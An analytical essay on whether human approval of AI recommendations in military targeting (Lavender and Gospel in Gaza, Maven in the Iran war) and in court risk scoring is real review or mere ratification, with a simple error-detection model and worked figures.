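# Nominal human approval in AI-assisted targeting and sentencing

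## What an approval step is, and when it is only ratification

Armed forces use software to pick targets for attack, and courts use it to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again. Officials in both fields assure the public that a person still makes the decision. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, as saying that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Virginia put a similar promise about criminal cases into law in 2025. When a law or policy reserves a decision for a human, what must that human do for the reservation to matter?

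The legal texts do little to distinguish approval from ratification. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) covers decisions from pretrial detention through sentencing to parole, and forbids making any of them "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". It does not define involvement, so a judge who signs whatever the printout suggests meets the requirement, as does one who spends an hour on the file. Cliff Hayes, the state delegate who introduced the bill, wanted to rule out something like the first judge's approach. He says in WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025) that the bill aims to prevent over-reliance on AI tools.

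American military policy has the same gap. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers only weapon systems, which on a plain reading leaves out software that only proposes targets. President Donald Trump ordered the department to update the directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would extend the "appropriate levels" wording to attacks that the military plans with AI, but NOTUS notes that the draft does not specify what that judgment would look like.

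### The two procedures

In targeting, a system combines intelligence and sensor data to nominate a person, building or vehicle. An analyst checks the nomination against the evidence, and a commander then authorises the strike or declines to. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the people who use a system, not the system itself, are responsible for complying with the law, and that its outputs should support human decisions and never replace them. Outsiders cannot easily check how closely practice follows this outline. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, but the public can read only the 2018 edition. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says only that officers "supposedly" review every target before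 a strike order.

In court, a tool takes facts about a defendant, such as age and criminal record, and returns a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely that person is to miss court or be arrested again. Some courts convert the score into a recommendation, such as "release". The judge then sets bail or passes sentence. A score alone doesn't propose an action, so a judge follows it only in the sense that the decision matches what the score points towards.

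Refusal also works differently in the two settings. A commander who turns down a nomination ends the matter, at least for that day, but a judge who turns down a recommendation has to make a different decision, which can also be wrong.

### Terms

An approval step is the point in a procedure where a person must accept or reject what a machine or another person has proposed. The software behind the proposal is usually a decision-support system, which proposes, ranks or scores but leaves the formal decision to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) dates these systems to the 1970s, when they relied heavily on intricate decision trees. The ICRC has published a definition of them that covers both targeting and sentencing, since it includes tools that inform decisions about whom to attack and about whom to detain and for how long.

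People describe both procedures as having a "human in the loop", but the phrase is used loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses it for an approach in which people take an active part in a system's operation, for instance by validating its output or making decisions. In the revised Pentagon doctrine, as NDTV quotes it, the phrase means systems in which "a human initiates actions", and the doctrine also describes future systems in which AI initiates them while a human monitors. An officer who glances at a screen and presses a button has initiated an action, but may not have been in control of it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction between a human who is technically present and one who is actually in control.

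An override is a human decision that departs from the recommendation, and the override rate is the share of recommendations that the reviewer rejects. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have checked the recommendation and found it right, or may have only ratified it. Ratification is approval that the reviewer would have given whether or not the recommendation was right.

Approval can become mere ratification for several reasons. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Experimenters have found it even in experienced radiologists. Another is fear. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear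 the consequences if it later proves right. Such an operator may see the error and approve it anyway. A third is selective use, where a judge follows or cites a score in some cases and not in others for reasons other than its accuracy.

How often people agree with a tool does not show whether they checked its output honestly or agreed because of one of these causes. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began to use a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending, while officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation. Officers frequently followed the tool, and the EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias. That conclusion seems premature, because officers who examined every score and found most of them sound would also have followed the tool frequently.

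### A test for ratification

Ratification is a claim about what the reviewer would have done had the proposal been wrong (or right), so no single approval can reveal it. Over many cases it does leave a trace. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the false rejection rate, the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects. Out of all recommendations, the reviewer lets through *e*(1 − *d*) that are wrong and (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) that are right. The wrong share among approved cases is therefore

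*e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

If *d* equals *f*, the factor (1 − *d*) appears in every term and cancels, which leaves *e*. The reviewer has rejected some cases, but errors make up the same proportion of the approved cases as of the original cases. This is still ratification, because the chance of approval does not depend on whether the proposal is right. Review reduces the proportion of errors only when *d* is greater than *f*, and increases it when *d* is less than *f*.

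Suppose a system issues 2,000 recommendations and 10% of them, or 200, are wrong. Each reviewer in the table rejects 190 cases, an override rate of 9.5%, and approves the other 1,810.

| What the reviewer does | *d* | *f* | Wrong cases rejected | Correct cases rejected | Wrong share among approved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects only errors | 95% | 0% | 190 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Catches half the errors | 50% | 5% | 100 | 90 | 5.5% |
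| Rejects without regard to error | 9.5% | 9.5% | 19 | 171 | 10% |
| Rejects correct cases more readily than wrong ones | 5% | 10% | 10 | 180 | 10.5% |

The reviewer who catches half the errors nearly halves the share of approved recommendations that are wrong. The one who rejects without regard to error leaves that share at 10%. An auditor who knew only the override rate could not tell any of the four reviewers apart, because that rate equals *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*, and different combinations of *d* and *f* can give the same result even when *e* is known.

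Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates how well people can tell two things apart (sensitivity) from how readily they raise the alarm (response bias). Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using it for human oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. A reviewer can raise *d* simply by rejecting more of everything, but *f* then rises too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models rather than people as overseers, illustrates its measures with a detection rate of 99% and a false rejection rate of 58%. With those rates, an overseer of the system with 10% errors would leave only about 0.3% of approved cases wrong, but would reject 62% of all cases, most of them correct. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm needless rejections do. In targeting, one may let a lawful target escape, and at a bail hearing, needlessly rejecting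 "release" can keep someone in jail who should have gone home.

Targeting has two human checks in a row, and the same arithmetic applies to each. If the analyst catches half the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct nominations, 5.5% of the nominations that reach the commander are wrong. A commander who performs equally well reduces that to about 3%. But the errors the analyst missed are likely to be the less obvious ones, and a commander who relies on the same summary may catch none of them. If so, the second approval adds nothing, and it may do harm if the analyst was less careful because they expected someone senior to look again.

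### What override rates and review times can show

A low override rate is compatible with excellent judgment. If a system is wrong 1% of the time, a perfect reviewer rejects 1% of its recommendations and approves the other 99%, which looks like rubber-stamping to someone who sees only the approval rate.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. That is a fair inference over a long run, at least about whether the review works, but not over a short one. With a 1% error rate, there is about a 60% chance that 50 recommendations in a row contain no error. The paper also suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's error rate. This would catch a reviewer who never objects, but every reviewer in the table would pass, with overrides at 9.5% and errors at 10%. A better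 suggestion in the paper is for whoever runs the procedure to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches, which measures *d* directly. Mitchell and colleagues likewise treat a missed planted error as direct evidence of degraded judgment. Even so, *d* has to be considered together with *f*, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error.

A high override rate, like a low one, does not show whether human review is sound. American judges often depart from risk scores, and they may do so because they know a fact that the tool lacked or because of a prejudice that the tool would have kept out. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that auditors check rejection rates, the reasons for rejection and the time spent, and that they also review individual cases qualitatively. It warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily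 indicate desirable oversight. Reasons help show whether an overseer identified the error, since a generally suspicious overseer will reject some faulty recommendations by accident. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore counts separately the rejections in which the overseer names the criterion that the recommendation violated.

A falling rate of disagreement is also ambiguous. It could mean that the system is improving or, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, that the reviewer is acquiescing more. No one can tell which from the reviewer's record alone, so someone has to measure *e* separately at both dates.

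Time spent on review is indirect evidence. Israeli officers reportedly approved targets in Gaza in as little as twenty seconds, a figure that Bollinger and colleagues repeat from earlier accounts. A time that short limits what a person can have read or watched, and if the check that the procedure calls for takes five minutes, it did not happen. Review times can prove little more than that. Twenty seconds might be enough to confirm one plain fact in a file that someone else has already examined carefully. A long review proves even less, because a person can spend an hour on a file and never seriously consider refusing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* sensibly compares the time available with the time a competent reviewer needs, and Mitchell and colleagues would look for reviews that get no longer as the material gets more complex. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes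 that case-by-case human control degrades into rubber-stamping when caseloads are high, so a detection rate from a quiet week may be a poor guide to a busy one.

### What the test leaves out

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) starts from the claim that the main objective of oversight is to reduce risk. The test above does the same, and leaves out other reasons to want a human decision, such as having someone who must answer for it. It also weighs every error equally, so a strike on an occupied school counts the same as one on an empty shed. It covers only the recommendations that reach the reviewer. If a system fails to flag evidence that a building is a clinic, or never singles out a defendant who needs a closer look, the reviewer may see nothing wrong to reject.

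The most serious difficulty is that both *d* and *f* require a known right answer, which is hard to obtain for strikes. Investigators may be unable to reach the site or establish who the dead were and what they were doing, and the armed force that chose the target often holds most of the evidence. When a reviewer rejects a nomination, there is no strike to investigate, so a false rejection may never be discovered.

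Courts keep better records, but when a judge detains a defendant, no one can observe whether that defendant would have come back for trial. Researchers can check a forecast of rearrest against later arrests. They cannot check in the same way whether four years was the right sentence, because that is partly a value judgment about what the offender deserves and how much weight mercy should have, and competent judges disagree about both. Langer and colleagues face the same problem with unfair outputs, since someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count how many a reviewer detects. The same override by a judge can correct an error under one standard and be an error under another.

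## Lavender and the twenty-second approvals reported in Gaza

The figure of twenty seconds comes from one Israeli intelligence officer, whom the journalist Yuval Abraham calls B. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, reconstructs how Israel chose people to bomb in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Abraham interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with the targeting software. They had good reason to stay anonymous. Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without government approval, according to a Washington Post investigation of December 2024 carried by the NZ Herald. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies Abraham's central claims.

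### How officers approved a person before the war

In earlier Gaza wars, the army used the term "human target" for senior military operatives whom its legal rules allowed it to kill at home, even with civilians around. To add a name to the target list, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find his address and contact details, and then establish in real time when he was at home. The army called this "incrimination". The list had a few dozen names, so intelligence staff could take them one at a time.

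Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* reports that sources also told the Guardian that several military staff used to discuss each target and a legal adviser used to sign it off. The Post's sources recalled similar rules for the "target bank", the army's store of vetted targets. Analysts needed at least two independent sources for an entry, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it.

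After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever his rank. B. said that the army did not know who the junior members were, because it had never routinely tracked them. It now had to apply a procedure for dozens of names to tens of thousands. Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Israel's signals-intelligence unit, Unit 8200, had written about this problem in a 2021 book published under a pen name. He called people a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

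### From a rating to a list of names

According to the officers, Lavender analyzed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The military gave it records of known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and it learned which characteristics they shared. It then looked for those characteristics in everyone else and gave almost every person a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The Post's sources said a rating could rise for reasons such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changing address or phone number, or being named in Hamas files. Frequent changes of address or phone number are weak evidence in a war, when people flee their homes and lose or lend their phones.

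The training examples also caused errors. A source who had worked with the data science team told Abraham that the team used "Hamas operative" loosely, and that the examples included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. The software would have learned to treat their communication patterns as signs of militancy, and given higher ratings to other civilians who phoned and messaged in similar ways. Officers said that it sometimes flagged police, relatives of militants, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that one had once owned.

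Someone must set a cut-off before a rating can make a person a proposed target. In a lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023, a commander in Unit 8200 who appeared as "Col. Yoav" described a tool that compared people with lists of known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, stressing that people made the final decisions. The army first used the tool in May 2021. He did not call it Lavender, though Abraham treats it as a similar machine. Abraham does not report which officers set the cut-off in the 2023 war, or at what rating. B. said only that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that his superiors shouted for more.

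Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, the best-known number in the article, and B. called that figure the peak. The total changed with the cut-off, and when the definition of a Hamas operative widened, he said, Lavender began to mark police and civil defence staff. So 37,000 is the number of people above the cut-off at one time, and the military did not necessarily approve or bomb all of them. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes two critics, Renic and Schwarz, who say that the point of such systems is "target expansion, not refinement". B.'s account supports them for the early weeks, although the same software with a higher cut-off would have produced a shorter list with fewer errors.

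### What the officer checked

At first Lavender was an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people it had selected, and judged that it had identified 90% of them correctly. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists wholesale. The sources said that from then on they had to treat Lavender's marking of a person much like an order, and were not required to ask why the machine had chosen that person or to look at the underlying intelligence.

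The only remaining check for junior suspects was whether the person was male. The army assumed that the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad contained no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. An officer could check by listening to the suspect's voice. B. said that he spent "20 seconds for each target at this stage", did dozens of these checks a day, and had "zero added value as a human". He said that if the suspect was a man, there was permission to bomb him, "subject to an examination of collateral damage".

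People who repeat the story often leave out that the twenty seconds covered only one approval step, the confirmation that a marked person was a valid target. A further check on civilian harm came later. Retellings also tend to attribute the figure to more officers than the original does. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* reports that human personnel typically spent about twenty seconds on each target, whereas in the original, one source describes what he personally did. Nobody has published a log of review times, and Abraham quotes no second officer who gives the same figure.

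Twenty seconds is plenty of time to hear whether a voice is male, so the officer would have noticed if a militant had given his phone to his wife. But however attentive the officer was, the check could not reveal that a man was a civilian, so it could not catch the mistake that B. described as the most common, in which a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, suggests automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue as the likely reasons officers went along with the twenty-second approvals. Pressure fits B.'s account. Automation bias fits it less well, because he knew that roughly one marking in ten was wrong and that his check would miss most of those errors. He was following a protocol, so training him to be more sceptical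 of software would have changed little unless the protocol also changed.

The officers did offer a defence. One told Abraham that it was worth an intelligence officer's time to verify a senior commander, but that for a junior militant the army should accept the machine's margin of error. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The strength of the first argument depends on how much labour a real check would have needed. The second seems mistaken about the reviewer's role, because at this step he could only remove people from the list, not add them. A vengeful soldier might have approved everyone, but the protocol already amounted to that for men.

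### From a name to a house

After an officer accepted a name, the army used software to track the person. One program, "Where's Daddy?", followed people the army had placed under surveillance and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered his family home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. According to Abraham, relatively junior officers could decide whom to track. One officer said that he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and that "in retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made."

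The army also set in advance how many civilians a strike was allowed to kill. One source put the limit at 20 for each junior operative, another at 15. B. remembered 15 in the first week, then five, then a higher number again. The army several times authorised more than 100 civilian deaths in a strike on a senior commander. Three sources said that it used only unguided bombs on junior suspects, to save expensive weapons, and that the unguided bombs collapsed the whole house.

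The New York Times later found a written basis for the upper figure. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024) reported that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. From 5 November, they needed special permission to endanger more than ten when the target was a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. B. instead remembered the limit dropping to five after a week. Practice in his operations room may have differed from the order, or he may have misremembered.

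To apply such a limit, an officer needs to know how many people are in the building. Officers often took that number from a model too. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors, compared phone use in each with pre-war levels, and assumed that a building's residents had left at the same rate as their neighbours. If half of a district had left, a house of ten was counted as a house of five. This method undercounts houses where people have crowded together, as they do in wartime. On 16 November 2023 the army hit a house on the edge of Gaza City and said it was aiming at a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war. Two surviving brothers told the Times that 52 people were inside and that at least 42 died. The neighbourhood was largely empty by then, so the formula would have given an estimate of only a handful of people in the building.

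Delays between locating a target and striking also caused errors. One of Abraham's sources described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved by 3 a.m., when the bomb fell on two other families. Kingsley and colleagues describe a similar strike on a money changer whom officers had last located seven hours earlier. He survived, but the strike killed two women. The 10% error figure excludes these cases because it measures only whether Lavender had picked the right kind of person.

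### Gospel and the approval of buildings

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, was publicly known before Lavender because the military advertised it. It proposes buildings and other physical objects as targets, while Lavender deals with people. The Post's sources said its algorithms searched intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks for the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and similar targets. An analyst vetted each recommendation, and a senior officer added those that passed to the target bank.

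Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had once produced 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the machine generated 100 a day. The military announced on 2 November 2023 that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. By mid-December it had struck more than 22,000, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military also said that Gospel was helping to reduce civilian casualties. None of these totals shows how many recommendations analysts rejected.

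Lavender and Gospel may be less separate than this suggests. The Post describes Gospel as an umbrella system that took in estimates from other algorithms and through which analysts made their queries. Either way, the twenty-second check applied to Lavender's targets. It relied on listening to a voice, which can't show whether a building is a weapons store, and no officer in Abraham's article describes an equivalent shortcut for buildings.

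### The military's reply

The IDF first responded in April 2024, in a statement that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024). It said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, and said it is not a list of people the army has confirmed as lawful targets. According to the statement, analysts must independently examine each target, the army weighs military advantage against civilian harm for each strike, and most of its munitions are precision-guided. The IDF also "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

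In June, the IDF (2024) published a longer account, which it was still updating in 2026. According to this account, a trained intelligence analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF says that analysts may not rely on Lavender alone, and that they must examine the basis of each Gospel suggestion before a target can go forward. It also says that the tools "do not generate new intelligence" that an analyst could not otherwise reach, and that they reduce errors by bringing relevant material together. It rejects as completely false the claim that they select targets autonomously.

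Much of this is consistent with much of what the officers said. They did not claim that Lavender launched strikes by itself, and B. mentioned a later check on civilian harm. B. was describing what he did, which could differ from the army's rule that an analyst must examine each target. The orders that reached his unit may also have been less strict than the written rules.

The two accounts conflict on prediction, though. Col. Yoav's lecture is awkward for the IDF because one of its own commanders described a tool that finds dangerous people by their likeness to known militants. The April statement could still be accurate if the army had retired that tool, or if it does not count ranking as prediction, but the statement addresses neither possibility. Another analysis for RUSI offers some expert support for a more modest reading of such systems, describing how software could point analysts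 to areas of interest without producing targets ready for attack. It also argues that most of the civilian deaths from air strikes were intentional and accounted for, which would make the choice of weapon and the tolerance for casualties more important than the software.

### What later reporting added

*'The machine did it coldly'* (McKernan and Davies, 2024), the Guardian's companion article, appeared on the same day as Abraham's. Because +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), the article is not independent confirmation, although it is sometimes treated as such. The two American newspaper investigations of December 2024 provide stronger corroboration because both newspapers did their own interviews, although neither says whether any of its sources had also spoken to Abraham.

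Kingsley and colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, of whom more than 25 had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. At least eight officers said that the amount of verification varied from unit to unit. Some units would confirm a man as a militant only if they overheard him speak about his own part in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military told the Times that officers always verified the information, that it was never policy to rely on Lavender alone, and that superiors would have overruled an analyst who did.

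The Post also found that vetting was uneven, taking between three minutes and five hours for a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender. Two people said that at the start of the war the army cut the human intelligence required to support a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male, which is the strongest support B.'s account has received. This person did not object to the reduction to one piece, "because it's war", but said that the army then sometimes dropped the work altogether.

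In these reports, some officers listened for real evidence and others accepted the listing, so a blanket claim in either direction is hard to sustain. The reports also bear on the IDF's claim that superiors would have caught the lazy analyst. The NZ Herald version of the Post investigation quotes former senior officers who said that reports to commanders did not distinguish findings by algorithms from findings by people. An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but a commander who didn't ask would not have known there was a prediction to question.

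The Times's sources described Lavender in terms closer to the IDF's, as one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. Six officers said that such databases were sometimes out of date. A Times article from April 2025, *Israel’s A.I. Experiments in Gaza War Raise Ethical Concerns* (Frenkel and Odenheimer, 2025), calls Lavender a machine-learning algorithm that Israel trained on confirmed Hamas members to predict who else might belong, in a passage that Al Ahed (2025) reproduced. It adds that Lavender's predictions were imperfect but that Israel used it to help choose targets at the start of the war. Given this article and the Post's three sources on the scoring, the reporting on balance supports the description of Lavender as a predictive system. The database and the predictor may be two parts of one tool.

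It is unclear how long the practice lasted, and nobody outside the army can settle the question without its records. Abraham's sources date the wholesale approval of Lavender to about two weeks into the war, but one of them, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save munitions. Another said that a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza, the tracking list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. If E. is right about the dates, officers both adopted the lists wholesale and bombed junior suspects on a large scale for only a very short time, though the others remember a longer period.

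Airwars, a monitoring group in London, counted 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. The Times used this figure, and Airwars cites it on its own site. The count is strong evidence of how deadly the campaign was and is consistent with an order that tolerated up to 20 civilian deaths. It doesn't show which strikes began with Lavender or what an officer looked at before approving them.

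### What the numbers imply

Reviewing each of the 37,000 people once at B.'s pace of 20 seconds each would take officers 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours. This total is hypothetical because officers may never have reviewed many of those marked and may have reviewed others far more carefully. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the "target factory" around the clock in the early days. The table divides the work among 300 people who do nothing else, at B.'s pace, at the Post's shortest and longest vetting times, and at one hour for comparison.

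| Time per review | Total for 37,000 people | Work for each of 300 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 6.2 hours |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 123 hours |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 617 hours |

With twelve-hour shifts, this staff could have spent an hour on each person in about ten days, or five hours on each in just over seven weeks. The actual workload was heavier, because the same soldiers also had to vet Gospel's recommendations and the lists kept changing. Even so, they could have reviewed a large part of the list in some depth. B.'s own workload also suggests that longer checks were possible. If "dozens" means 60 a day, his checks took 20 minutes of that day, and spending five minutes on each would have taken five hours. He may have had other duties, but the officer who defended the short check said that junior militants were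 not worth the manpower, not that a longer check was impossible.

Applied to the full list, the 10% error rate gives about 3,700 people whom Lavender marked wrongly, but sampling error alone makes that uncertain. If the "several hundred" people sampled were 300, the usual 95% margin runs from about 6.6% to 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The choice of cut-off could matter more. The sample came from the people Lavender was selecting at the time, and those it added later, at a lower cut-off, would have had lower ratings and probably more errors among them. As an invented example, if Lavender wrongly marked 10% of the first 20,000 people and 25% of the next 17,000, it would have made 6,250 errors, an overall rate of 17%.

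Abraham's account is unclear about what the checkers counted as correct. He reports that they tested for affiliation with Hamas, but then describes the remaining 10% as people who did not belong to its military wing, which is a different standard. A police officer on the Hamas government's payroll is affiliated with Hamas in some sense, but under the rule that the IDF itself cites, he is a lawful target only if he belongs to an organised armed group or takes a direct part in hostilities. If the checkers counted people like him as correct, the share of unlawful targets on the list was higher than 10%. Abraham does not say how they decided such cases, or how often they disagreed.

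A check of sex removes only women from the list and approves every man. If all 3,700 people wrongly listed were men or boys, it would remove nobody and leave the error rate unchanged. If one in five were female, which is a guess and probably a generous one, it would remove 740 and leave 2,960 errors among 36,260 approved names, or 8.2%. That is a small gain for very little work, and on the army's assumption that no militant is a woman, the check would not reject any correct names.

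Suppose instead that a fuller review had caught half of the errors and wrongly rejected 5% of the correct names. It would have spared 1,850 people whom Lavender had marked by mistake and removed 1,665 real operatives from the list, at least until someone found better evidence. An army weighing these outcomes would also have to count the relatives and neighbours in the same house as each target.

None of this shows how many people were killed in error. Aircraft did not strike everyone on the list, and some strikes missed the person they were meant for. In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence checked after a strike whether the targeted person was dead and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. Abraham's sources said that the army stopped these checks for junior suspects marked by the software, to save time, and that the air force told them only whether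 the building had blown up.

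## The Maven Smart System and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal inquiry say that American forces fired the missiles. Those forces had prepared the day's targets with the Maven Smart System, the American military's main targeting software. The school stayed on the target list after a series of human reviews, whereas some of the men whom Lavender marked in Gaza reportedly got only one quick check before officers accepted them as targets.

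### What Maven does

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analytics company, became the main contractor. Palantir's platform, the Maven Smart System, combines many sources of intelligence on one map. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, calls it "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. She says white dots on the map carry details such as what an object is and whether it is friendly.

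The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, describes the system more fully in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources to its version by 2024. Image-recognition models search live drone and satellite video and draw a yellow box around each potential target, and a person can then validate the label. When the user selects a target, the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit it and ranks them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the strike and watch the result in the same program. According to the Pentagon's chief AI officer, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems before Maven.

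The platform now also uses language models, chiefly Anthropic's Claude, which scans and summarises documents. Military Times reports that Claude also ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. If so, a military lawyer may begin the review with a justification for the strike already written.

A target can enter Maven in more than one way. The software may detect something in a video feed, or find a candidate by cross-referencing military databases with public information (Defense One, 2026). Staff can also load a site that analysts chose years earlier. Albergotti reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), for the news site Semafor, that the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, and much less for fixed sites already on its lists. Pentagon data from 2024 showed that Maven identified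 objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. These are the best-known accuracy figures for Maven, but they have little bearing on Minab because they are old and concern recognising objects in images. The school was a building at a known address with the wrong description.

### The pace

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Harding (2026), in *AI at war in Iran*, gives 5,500 strikes for the first 11 days, and the Trump administration claimed 11,000 targets after about a month. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But in Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, said the campaign was nearly "double the scale"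 of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. That is hard to reconcile with a tenfold increase, which makes more sense as a measure of how fast staff can prepare targets. Manson cautions that the 1,000 strikes were not due only to AI.

Her own figures are for targets processed. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she says Maven could handle about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, and 5,000 a day afterwards. CSIS reports a fivefold gain in speed, citing an unnamed official quoted in her book. Neither source gives the number of those targets that a person approved or rejected.

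The figures still give an idea of how much attention each target could get. In a series of army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a Maven targeting cell of roughly 20 people performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people each worked twelve hours and divided 1,000 targets among them, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time. With 5,000 targets, each would get just under three minutes. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, claims that one person did the planning work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks, which is about five minutes a target at twelve hours a day. Sankar's company sells the product, and planning is a different job from approval, but if his claim is accurate, the planner could not have looked into many targets closely.

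Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but was won over, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen. He could see little of why the software had picked them. This resembles what the officer B. said about Gaza, but with less detail. GZERO Media gives no review time or error rate, and does not say what happened after he clicked. He may only have been passing candidates on to someone else, in which case a commander still had to authorise any strike. If nearly all the proposals were sound, a careful reviewer would also have accepted nearly all of them. His limited view of the software's reasoning is more worrying, because it left him to judge each proposal mainly by how far he trusted the machine.

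### How a school stayed on the target list

The school, Shajareh Tayyebeh, stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the two in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website, and Reuters found it in a list of Iranian businesses.

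The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies Centcom with target data, still coded the building as part of the military installation, according to Just Security. The main target database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed but logged the change in a tool that was not connected to the main database. The Decoder also reports that people reviewed the building several times but none of them updated its entry.

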